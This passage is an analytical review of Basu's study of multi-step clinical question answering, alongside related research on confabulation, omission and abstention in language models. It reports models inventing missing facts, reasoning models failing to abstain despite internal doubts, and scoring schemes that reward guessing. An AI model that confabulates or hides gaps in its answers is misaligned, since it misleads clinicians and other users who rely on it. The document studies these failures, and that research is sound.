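Five short passages are a limited test of that idea. They add at most 1,000 characters, and a program that looks for text resembling the question is likely to miss evidence for later steps. For example, deciding whether a patient qualifies for extra screening may require a genetic result that shares no words with the question. Adding related passages found through search by meaning did raise the number of correct answers at level 1 from 34 to 45, so for at least some of the simplest questions, the needed fact was probably missing or hard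 to find.

### What the cut removed

Truncating the records could produce a depth penalty by itself if it removed more of the evidence for deep questions than for shallow ones. Basu checked for this with an audit planned in advance. For each question, a program searched the truncated record for the significant words of four or more letters in the reference answer. It found at least one of these words for 79% of level-1 questions and for 93% to 95% of questions at the other levels. Basu concludes that truncation did not put deeper questions at a disadvantage.

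One shared word is very weak evidence that the text still contains the answer. Suppose the sentence "Gdansk shuts on 3 and 4 July" disappears from the note about order 52, and the reference answer is "The Gdansk plant shuts on 3 and 4 July". Three of the four longer words in that answer (Gdansk, plant and shuts) still occur elsewhere in the note. The question would pass the audit, and even a stricter version that required 30% of the words, although nobody could answer it. Only about 134 of the 301 questions on the medical records passed the stricter version (44%, 50%, 52% and 39% at levels 1 to 4).

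Basu repeated the audit with a program that compares the meaning of sentences, and again found that level-1 questions were the least well supported. That program has a similar weakness, because a passage about the same drug at a different visit can closely resemble the reference answer.

Both versions also count a question as supported when only part of its evidence survives the cut, but a level 4 question needs all of it. If each entry independently had a 50% chance of surviving, a question that needs one entry would be answerable 50% of the time, and one that needs four about 6% of the time.

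The test with 32,000 characters is better evidence for Basu's position. If missing text caused the decline, four times as much text should have reduced it. Instead, the decline became steeper, and total correct answers fell from 74 to 64. Something other than missing text must therefore be making the deeper questions hard, perhaps in part the difficulty of finding an entry in a longer text.

But 32,000 characters still leave out much of a typical record. Which part is left out matters because the reference answers describe the patient as of the last entry, and a question about current allergies usually depends on recent notes. Fleming and colleagues therefore kept the end of each record when they had to shorten it. Basu gives the length of the excerpt but not which end of the record was removed. If the excerpt began with the oldest entries, quadrupling its length would mostly have added old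 history.

When Fleming and colleagues gave GPT-4 the last 32,768 tokens of a record instead of the last 2,048, the share of its responses that clinicians judged correct rose from 51.8% to 60.1%. When they gave it the entire record in parts and let it revise its answer after each one, the share rose to 65.0%. The first change was a sixteenfold increase in text, whereas Basu tested a fourfold increase.

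Shortening the patient's history also lowers a model's score more on some tasks than on others. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a test built on dialogues derived from patients' records, Claude Sonnet scored 0.885 on one task with the full history and 0.508 with only the last visit. On another task, the same restriction lowered its score from 0.474 to 0.354.

*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used the same MedAlign records and located the reference answer in the record for 270 patient-question pairs. With the same information for Basu's questions, one could check directly which answers remained after the cut and measure the depth penalty on those questions alone.

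### Depth or completeness

The kind of answer required also differs by level. At level 1, 108 of the 111 questions ask for a fact, while at level 4, 80 of the 102 ask the model to compose something, such as a summary. Accuracy could fall because summaries are harder to get fully right than single facts, regardless of the number of linked steps.

Basu adjusted for the type of question and found a steeper decline, with a factor of 0.57 per level. But type and level nearly coincide, so the adjustment relies on few comparable questions. Comparisons are the only type with a useful number of questions at three levels. The model got 8 of 16 right at level 2, 8 of 30 at level 3 and 4 of 20 at level 4. This is the best evidence in the study that depth itself matters, though some of the level-2 comparisons are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a white-cell count was high, which a guess would get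 right about half the time.

Strict marking probably steepens the decline too. Two physicians re-marked 100 of the responses. One required full agreement with the reference answer and accepted 13, while the other required only the central point to be right and accepted 26. GPT-4o-mini accepted 14, so it was applying the strict standard. The physicians disagreed mainly about partial answers to questions with long reference answers. These questions are probably the level-4 summaries, and the prompt had told the model to answer concisely.

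The grading standard may also explain why accuracy was so low overall. In 2023, Fleming and colleagues had clinicians reject a response only if it was clinically inappropriate, contained an error that would change its interpretation, or failed to address the instruction. By that standard, GPT-4 was right 51.8% of the time when given about 2,000 tokens of the record. Basu gave the newer GPT-4o about as much text and measured 26.2% accuracy.

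The accuracy curve can also depend on which model marks the answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 re-marked GPT-4o's responses, its marks matched GPT-4o-mini's on 89% of them and still showed a clear decline from level 1 to level 4. At level 3, though, it accepted 6 of the 42 answers, while GPT-4o-mini had accepted 10.

### Fewer inventions and more omissions

The structured prompt changed the mix of errors far more than it changed accuracy. Basu reports that confabulation fell from 9.6% of responses to 0.3%, while omission rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. The question counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the count for reasoning errors is found by subtracting the other three outcomes from the total.

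| Outcome | Direct answering | Structured prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74 | 58 | −16 |
| Omission | 177 | 229 | +52 |
| Confabulation | 29 | 1 | −28 |
| Reasoning error | 21 | 13 | −8 |

The fall from 29 confabulations to 1 is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the loss of 16 correct answers is a real effect. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of questions, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. Both prompts used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could show whether the loss is real, but that requires the individual results.

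Basu says structured reasoning converts hallucination to omission. The totals do not show this, because they are net changes and don't track individual questions. All 29 confabulations may have become omissions, but the totals would be the same if 28 confabulations had become correct answers while 44 correct answers and 8 reasoning errors became omissions. The second possibility is far-fetched, but ruling it out would require the results for each question.

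Even if all 29 confabulations became omissions, they would account for only part of the increase of 52. At least 23 of the new omissions must have replaced correct answers or reasoning errors.

The structured prompt was still fairly selective, removing confabulations much more often than correct answers. Under direct answering, 124 responses were not omissions. If the prompt had only made the model more reluctant to answer in general, withholding 52 of these at random, it would have removed about 31 correct answers, 12 confabulations and 9 reasoning errors. The actual net losses were 16, 28 and 8. The share of correct answers among responses that were not omissions rose from 60% to 81%.

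With direct answering, responses showed a similar shift from confabulation to omission as questions became deeper. Between levels 1 and 4, omissions rose from 52.3% to 72.5% of responses, and confabulations fell from 12.6% to 5.9%. In GPT-4o's responses, omissions rose from 56.8% to 81.4%. Basu interprets this as models increasingly declining to attempt a synthesis, but they may have attempted one and left things out.

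Basu had seen a smaller shift in an earlier run on 22 level-3 questions. With chain-of-thought reasoning, confabulations fell from 13 to 10, omissions rose from 3 to 5, and correct answers rose from 5 to 7. Changes of two or three responses out of 22 could easily be chance. The earlier run differed more notably from the main experiment in its direct answers, 59% of which were confabulations. In the main run, the published rates imply at most 9 confabulations among the 42 direct answers at level 3, or 21%. Basu mentions replacing the marking scheme after an initial pilot. If this run was that pilot, the distinction between confabulation and omission may have changed between the two runs.

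### How reliable the labels are

Three physicians checked GPT-4o-mini's marking of 79 responses. In 96% of cases, their majority agreed with the model on whether the response was correct. They agreed less often on the type of error: 89% for reasoning errors, 83% for omissions and 73% for confabulations. If the 83% agreement held for all the direct answers, about 30 of the 177 omissions would belong in another class, as many as all the confabulations.

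The 79 responses the physicians checked all came from direct answering. Responses to the structured prompt, which they did not check, look quite different because they include quotations and a visible chain of reasoning before the answer. Gu and colleagues' scoring program often missed answers inside long explanations. If GPT-4o-mini did the same, it could have marked some complete responses as omissions.

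The marker also seems to have worked without the patient's record. Basu says it scored responses against the reference answers, and first tested it on sets of a question, a reference answer and a response. The form defines hallucination as stating facts that are absent from the record or contradict medical knowledge. A marker without the record can only infer that a fact is absent from it when the response doesn't match the reference answer. It might then count a true detail as a hallucination because the clinician left it out of the reference answer.

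The form has no obvious category for a partial answer. If a response names only one of five recommended cancer screenings, omission is the closest listed error, though it doesn't quite fit. The marker could therefore have classed both abstentions and incomplete answers as omissions.

Three clinicians wrote reference answers to MedAlign's statin question for the same patient. One named four statins and the side effects of each, another named two and said why the patient had stopped taking them, and the third named two without further detail. A response of "Yes, simvastatin" answers the question, but a strict marker using the longest reference answer could call it wrong and count it as an omission.

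Basu regards the shift as favourable for safety because an omission can prompt a clinician to check the record. That reasoning applies to abstentions, which the clinician can see, but the published totals don't show how many of the 229 omissions were abstentions.

### Noticing a gap or having to quote

According to Basu, breaking a question into explicit steps causes the model to detect that the record lacks the evidence, so it stops instead of inventing an answer. The selective loss of confabulations fits this account. But the prompt made the model quote the relevant entries as well as break the question into steps.

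Requiring quotations could by itself produce the shift from confabulation to omission. One of the small models in the 2023 study could read only about 2,000 tokens of the record, and it answered that the patient had never taken a statin. A model that finds no statin in a shortened record can easily answer "never" instead of "not mentioned". If it has to quote the line that supports its answer, it finds nothing to quote, and "not mentioned" becomes the natural response. This would happen as readily on a one-step question as on a four-step one.

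Extended thinking offers a rough comparison, since it adds reasoning without requiring quotations. It lowered confabulation modestly at levels 1 and 2 without raising omissions, which fell from 52.3% to 45.9% at level 1 and hardly changed at level 4 (72.5% to 71.6%). This suggests that quoting did more than reasoning to produce the shift. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the extended thinking was hidden and perhaps brief, and there is no evidence that the model used it to break the questions into steps.

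The model was right to stop where truncation had removed the evidence, even though the marker recorded an error, but the other extra omissions were mistakes. The loss of 16 correct answers shows that the prompt made the model fail on at least some questions it could answer, but the remaining new omissions could be of either kind.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that a shortened record can produce much the same mix of errors without any special prompt. The model received half as much text as the others, and 70% of its responses were omissions and 4.3% were confabulations. Basu attributes this to a cautious tendency in the model, but having less of the record to answer from is an equally plausible reason.

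Some of the omissions may also be responses that were cut off by a length limit. The structured prompt puts the answer last, after a list, quotations and a chain of reasoning. A low limit would have cut some responses off before the answer, as happened in Rao and colleagues' first test of GPT-4o, and the marker would have recorded these as omissions. Basu does not state a limit on response length.

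Separating these explanations would take four prompts, asking for quotations, steps, both, or neither. Each would need to be tested on questions whose evidence is known to be in the text, and again on the same questions with that evidence deleted. A prompt that helps a model notice missing evidence should increase abstentions only when the evidence has been deleted, while one that merely makes answering more laborious should increase them in both cases.

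## Other measurements of confabulation and omission

Basu measured the shift from confabulation to omission with one structured prompt on one set of medical records. Researchers who counted invented and missing answers with other prompts and models disagree about both the direction and the size of the shift. Some told a model to write steps and others tested models trained to reason, which may have different effects. The choice of questions also affects the error count, since an abstention is an error only when the question can be answered.

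### Ninety-five models on clinical text

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested step-by-step prompting far more widely than Basu did. They gave 95 models 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included making a diagnosis, writing a summary and identifying the medical terms in a note. Each model did every task twice, once told to return only the answer and once told to work step by step first. Every item has a reference answer, so declining to answer earns no credit.

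Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, fell from 44.8 to 43.3 on a 100-point scale, and GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point and none gained more than 2.2. Rewording the prompts in four ways for four of the models led to losses of similar size, so the original wording doesn't explain the result.

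Wu and colleagues grouped the models by their direct scores and found that the average loss shrank almost linearly from the weakest group to the strongest. Individual models varied widely around this trend, however. The small Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.2 points, while Qwen3-32B lost about 6.5 whether its trained reasoning was on or off.

The losses also grew with the length of the reasoning. For four models, the team sorted responses into ten groups by length and compared each group's scores with the direct scores on the same items. From the shortest reasoning to the longest, the relative loss grew from about 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. Comparing the same items removes much of the effect of difficulty, but hard items might both produce longer reasoning and be hurt more by it. Nobody measured the depth of these tasks, but if deeper questions produce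 longer reasoning, as they did in Basu's experiment, the pattern suggests that prompting for steps increases the depth penalty on clinical text.

Some of the loss may come from scoring. For summaries and question answering, the score counts the words and phrases that a response shares with the reference, so a correct answer in different words can lose points. Wu and colleagues also limited one analysis to models that gave a valid response after their reasoning more than 90% of the time, which suggests that some other models often failed to give one. The published averages don't separate invalid responses from wrong answers.

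Scores fell less when the reasoning reused more of the medical concepts in the patient's text, which supports Basu's idea of making a model quote the record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers and more abbreviations for laboratory tests, which are easy to misread or misplace.

### Flaws in the reasoning text

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for flaws in the reasoning of four models on three tasks. One task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would die, and the other two were to make a diagnosis. The flaws were claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports (hallucination), important facts from the record that are missing from the reasoning (omission), and reasoning that breaks off or doesn't include enough to justify the answer (incompleteness). One piece of reasoning could have several of these flaws.

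| Share of reasoning texts with this flaw | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incompleteness | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

In three of the four models, confabulation was far more common than omission, the reverse of Basu's count. But Basu classified final answers, while this audit covers the text before them. If a model invented a delivery date for order 52 and then correctly worked out that the plant shuts on 3 and 4 July, the invented date would count as a hallucination in the audit, but Basu's marker would record a correct answer. Reasoning that covers every relevant fact and ends in "I cannot tell" contains no omission by the audit's definition.

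The audit also has no baseline, because a direct answer has no reasoning text to check, so it can't show whether writing steps changed the mix of errors. A clinician reviewed a random sample of 200 judgements and confirmed at least 97% of the flaws that o3 reported. False alarms were therefore rare, but the review doesn't show how many flaws o3 missed.

The flaws also don't explain the lower scores very well. GPT-4o had the fewest flaws, yet it lost 3.5 points across all tasks with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5-72B and 3.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. Me-LLaMA also lost 3.0 points, although o3 labeled nearly all its reasoning incomplete. Flaws and losses might match more closely on the three audited tasks alone, but Wu and colleagues don't report losses for those tasks separately.

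A strict format can cause errors. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, gave Qwen3-8B 100 multi-hop questions that it had failed at the first attempt, with all the evidence in the prompt. After each wrong attempt, the model had to diagnose its mistake before trying again, either in free text or in a fixed form enforced by a program that blocked any token that would break it. The form offered five types of error, including hallucination and wrong formatting. Accuracy fell from 50% with free text to 38% with the form, a gap that chance would produce about 6% of the time. With the fixed form, the model's first diagnosis was wrong formatting on 96 of the 100 questions, and on 58 it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out.

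The model produced these labels itself, so they don't measure its actual errors. They do suggest one way Basu's structured prompt could have reduced the number of correct answers, by shifting the model's effort towards the required format. However, Basu's prompt only specified a format, and it was given to a much larger model.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training models to reason tends to make them confabulate more on questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones. Someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The correct response to every unanswerable question is to abstain,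 since the available information doesn't support a definite answer.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and then solved the completed problem.

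Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Higher limits raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but correct abstention did not improve on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on another set of mathematics problems. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning text often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to decline to answer it.

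Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to training by testing versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had published after successive training stages. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention. The team suspects that this reward favours definite answers whether or not the evidence supports them. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions.

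The judge in these tests was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge's error rate on reasoning models' responses is unknown. The team also counted partial answers and answers with caveats as abstentions, not only responses such as "I cannot tell".

### Facts from memory

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested models without documents on questions that have answers, so every abstention was an error of omission. The questions came from SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions often need several hops, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year that Picasso died. Most models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't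 know".

Six models could run with thinking off or on. The table gives the percentage of all questions that each model answered wrongly and the percentage it left unanswered, with thinking off and then at a low setting. The unanswered percentage is 100 minus the published percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, no answer | FRAMES, wrong | FRAMES, no answer |
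|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 58.0 → 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 7.6 → 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 |

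Qwen3-8B's results on SimpleQA closely resemble Basu's shift. Its accuracy barely changed (3.8% to 3.3%), but its responses to nearly half of all questions changed from a wrong answer to no answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the opposite direction on the same questions. Trained reasoning can therefore turn confabulations into omissions or omissions into confabulations.

The prompts account for some of the differences between models. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions when told to answer only if sure, so Zhao and colleagues dropped that instruction for them. They also told Claude to use all of its allotted thinking tokens, but only in the version with thinking.

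In the table, thinking generally raised accuracy more on FRAMES, whose questions take more hops, than on SimpleQA. GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES and 21 on SimpleQA, and the two Qwen3 models gained about nine points on FRAMES and nothing on SimpleQA. Only Claude gained less on FRAMES than on SimpleQA, and the difference was slight. The overall pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps a model combine facts it already has, although the two sets of questions differ in more than the number of hops.

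### Longer thinking and the decision to answer

Zhao and colleagues then varied the length of thinking in 14 models. Accuracy rose consistently with longer thinking in very few of them. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave fewer wrong answers with longer thinking.

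Whether wrong answers fell or rose, the change came mostly from how often the model answered. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the wrong answers that Grok-3 mini stopped giving with longer thinking became abstentions, and the rest became correct answers. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. The analysis covered only changes that matched each model's overall trend, so these percentages don't show how many questions moved the other way.

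The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this can happen. On one question about an award, it first guessed that the year was "maybe" 2005, then mentioned sources it could not consult, and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. These percentages are weaker support than they seem, because if the high-effort reasoning is eight times as long, the wrong answer would appear after about three times as many tokens as at low effort.

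Some of the abstentions recorded for Gemini 2.5 Flash may come from interrupted reasoning instead of caution. On one question, the model stopped partway through its reasoning and abstained when limited to 256 thinking tokens, but finished and gave a confident wrong answer when limited to 512. A length limit could similarly have produced some of the omissions in Basu's study.

Information theory explains why longer thinking adds so little accuracy here. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

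probability of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

If the model has learned nothing about a birthday, m is 365 and I is zero, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (A random guess would actually fail 99.7% of the time.) Wan and colleagues also used this inequality, but it has more force here because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

The bound treats an abstention as a failure, so it can't predict the mix of errors. That depends on a product:

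share of wrong answers = share of questions answered × error rate among those answers.

Turning thinking on reduced the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97.4% to 62.7%. The share of those answers that were wrong also fell, from 84.6% to 64.8%. If longer reasoning makes a model answer more often without making its answers more accurate, the model will answer a larger share of all questions wrongly.

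Longer thinking can reduce confabulation when the model can use it to look up evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool and had it think longer on a set of difficult research questions. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, longer thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

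Taking the most common answer from several attempts also reduced wrong answers, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini with 15 attempts. Most of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions, probably because invented answers vary between attempts, which makes "I don't know" more likely to be the most common answer.

### Matched videos with and without an answer

A model that abstains on everything would score perfectly on unanswerable questions, so a fair test also needs answerable questions that are otherwise alike. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) has 1,404 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions about videos of simulated physics. In some pairs, one video shows the outcome and the other hides it behind a wall or ends before it is certain. In others, both questions use the same video, but one asks about something that isn't there, such as a ball of a colour that never appears.

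The table shows how often several models abstained on the unanswerable member of each pair and how often they wrongly abstained on the answerable one. The first prompt had no instruction about abstaining, while the second included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | No mention: unanswerable | No mention: answerable | Told to abstain: unanswerable | Told to abstain: answerable |
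|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 49% | 1.5% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 34% | 0.9% | 63% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 1.5% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 30% | 1.5% | 86% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 29% | 1.4% | 74% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, no thinking | 38% | 1.4% | 66% | 2.8% |

Under the first prompt, thinking raised correct abstention in Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it in Qwen3-VL. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a developer trained the reasoning. But a single instruction can reverse the effect even for the same pair of models. Under the second prompt, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained correctly more often than the non-thinking version, though it also made a few more wrong refusals. The instruction made a much larger difference than thinking did.

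Asking for a reason had no such reliable effect. A third prompt required a reason in one field and the final answer in another. Correct abstention rose from 34% to 41% in Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. In Qwen3-VL without thinking it rose from 38% to 44%, but wrong refusals also rose, from 1.4% to 5.4%. In a smaller model, LLaVA-Video-7B, correct abstention fell from 35% to 15%. This prompt changes the output format as well as the reasoning, so it is only a rough test of step-by-step prompting.

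Lower effort left Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate unchanged but altered the kind of confabulation. Pramono and colleagues sampled about 100 unsupported answers at each effort level and sorted them by cause. Of these unsupported answers, 96% at low effort described something that was not in the video, compared with 87% at normal effort. Most of the rest drew an invalid conclusion from what the video did show. In samples of this size, a nine-point gap could occur by chance a few percent of the time.

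The team also trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller version, for one type of video. The classifier could often tell answerable from unanswerable cases of another type. In the best test, it ranked an unanswerable case above an answerable one 91% of the time. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best layer after seeing the test results. The classifier worked almost as well on cases where the model had confabulated.

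They then shifted those internal numbers in the direction that marked missing evidence. This raised the model's refusals on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt permitted abstention, but only from 0% to 1% when the prompt didn't mention it. In this model, permission to abstain seems to let an existing signal affect the answer. Basu's requirement to quote evidence could have worked in a similar way, without improving the model's reasoning. But the prompt's effect was weaker in a second model and absent in a third, so it may not apply to the models Basu tested.

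### Documents that contradict the model

A model may also hedge because its memory disagrees with a document. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions, half of them about very obscure people, places and works. After each first reply, the model saw a document with a false answer and had to reason step by step, rate its confidence and answer again.

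Trained reasoning barely changed how often the models hedged on the obscure questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged on 46% with thinking off and 48% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged on 51% with thinking off and 50% with it on. With about 100 questions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Every condition also asked for written steps, so the experiment measured the effect of adding trained reasoning to prompted steps, not the effect of either one alone.

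Jeripity Venkata labeled a response "hedged" if it matched neither the true answer nor the document's false one. The label covers statements of doubt, responses the program couldn't read, and newly invented answers. Gemini, for instance, sometimes gave a third answer, such as Venice as a birthplace. The hedging rates therefore combine abstention with confabulation and could hide a shift between them.

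### Scoring and the incentive to guess

Two models with trained reasoning and similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the company's GPT-5-thinking-mini and older o4-mini on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Of the questions it attempted, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 46% right, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

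OpenAI attributes much confabulation to tests that count only correct answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to favour guessing, even unintentionally.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses w points and an abstention scores zero. A model with probability p of being right gains, on average,

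p − (1 − p)w

by answering. This is positive only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With no penalty, any guess is worth making, but with a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

On accuracy alone, OpenAI's o4-mini leads the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points, but even a very small penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking. If a right answer scored one point and a wrong answer lost w points, o4-mini would score 24 − 75w per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26w. GPT-5-thinking-mini would therefore lead whenever w was more than about 0.04.

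The same incentive can affect experiments on reasoning and may help explain why none of Sánchez's agents abstained. In Basu's study, the models were not told the consequences of a wrong answer in any published condition. Changing the prompt can alter what a model treats as acceptable as well as how it reasons.

The split between wrong answers and abstentions can vary considerably while accuracy stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, apparently the same model as GPT-5-thinking-mini under another name, on a sample of SimpleQA at low reasoning effort, with a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. It answered 22.1% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the accuracy that OpenAI reported. But it got 41% wrong, compared with 26% in OpenAI's test, and it abstained less often, by about 15 percentage points.

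## What each error costs those who rely on the answer

A prompt that replaces wrong answers with missing ones is worth using only if missing answers do less harm than wrong ones. Basu argues that they do, because a clinician will follow up on an omission. The experiment did not test this claim, since no clinician acted on the answers.

The claim is plausible for open abstentions, where the reader has to spend time checking and there is some risk that a busy reader won't. An incomplete answer gives the reader no reason to check. Someone who asks about order 52 and is told only "3 July" may send a lorry to a closed plant on 4 July. For the reader, an incomplete answer is therefore more like a confabulation than an abstention. Basu's totals don't separate incomplete answers from abstentions.

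### What readers notice

Park and colleagues measured how often people spot different flaws in a model's reasoning. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a benchmark label of morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each situation they prepared two chains of reasoning, one ending in the labelled verdict and one in the opposite verdict. Some chains were sound, while others had a deleted step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

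Each of 800 paid online participants saw one chain. They said whether it contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last column of the table shows the share of participants who missed the flaw and still rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

| Flaw in the chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed it and relied on the model |
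|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Skipped step (omission) | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Participants missed 61% of the omissions, nearly twice the rate for contradictions or inventions. Once they had missed a flaw, its type made less difference to whether they relied on the model. About 45% did so after missing an omission, compared with 47% for contradictions and 39% for inventions. Omissions led to more misplaced reliance mainly because fewer people noticed them.

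The wording of the question probably widened the gap, because a skipped step is not obviously a factual or logical error. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Some also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. Participants reported an error in 4% of sound chains whose verdict matched the benchmark's label and in 27% of those whose verdict didn't.

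Participants also reported errors more often in chains with hedged wording (50.4%) than in chains with confident wording (40.5%), although their agreement and trust hardly changed. The effect was largest for omissions.

Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that Park and colleagues had not altered. They collected explanations of 200 situations from six models and had GPT-5.2 label the flaws. Omissions accounted for roughly 56% to 68% of what they call "profiled chains". These are probably percentages of the flawed chains only, since they give GPT-5.2's own overall error rate as 23%. If readers spotted flaws in these chains as often as they did in the experiment, omissions would make up 70% to 80% of the flaws they missed.

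However, a chain that skips a step can still reach the right answer, so a reader who misses the omission may not be harmed. The verdicts in the study were also moral judgements, which participants couldn't look up. None of the chains ended in "I cannot tell", so the study is evidence about hidden omissions but not about abstentions.

### Missing actions in medical advice

In medical advice, the missing item may be a test or a treatment. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They added 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 (could cause severe harm if carried out) to 9 (could cause severe harm if left out). Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 was an error of commission,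 and leaving out one rated 7 to 9 was an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In a test of 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering, following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The medical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

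For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, the only ones where leaving out an action would count as severe. This makes the worst model's 24.6% rate of severe failures look more serious. If four-fifths of those failures were omissions, the model left out something essential in about half of the cases where it could have done so.

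Unlike many of Basu's omissions, these are hidden gaps in a plan that otherwise looks useful. As Wu and colleagues put it, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". The adviser that recommends nothing also represents abstention poorly, because a doctor who gets no answer would normally ask someone else.

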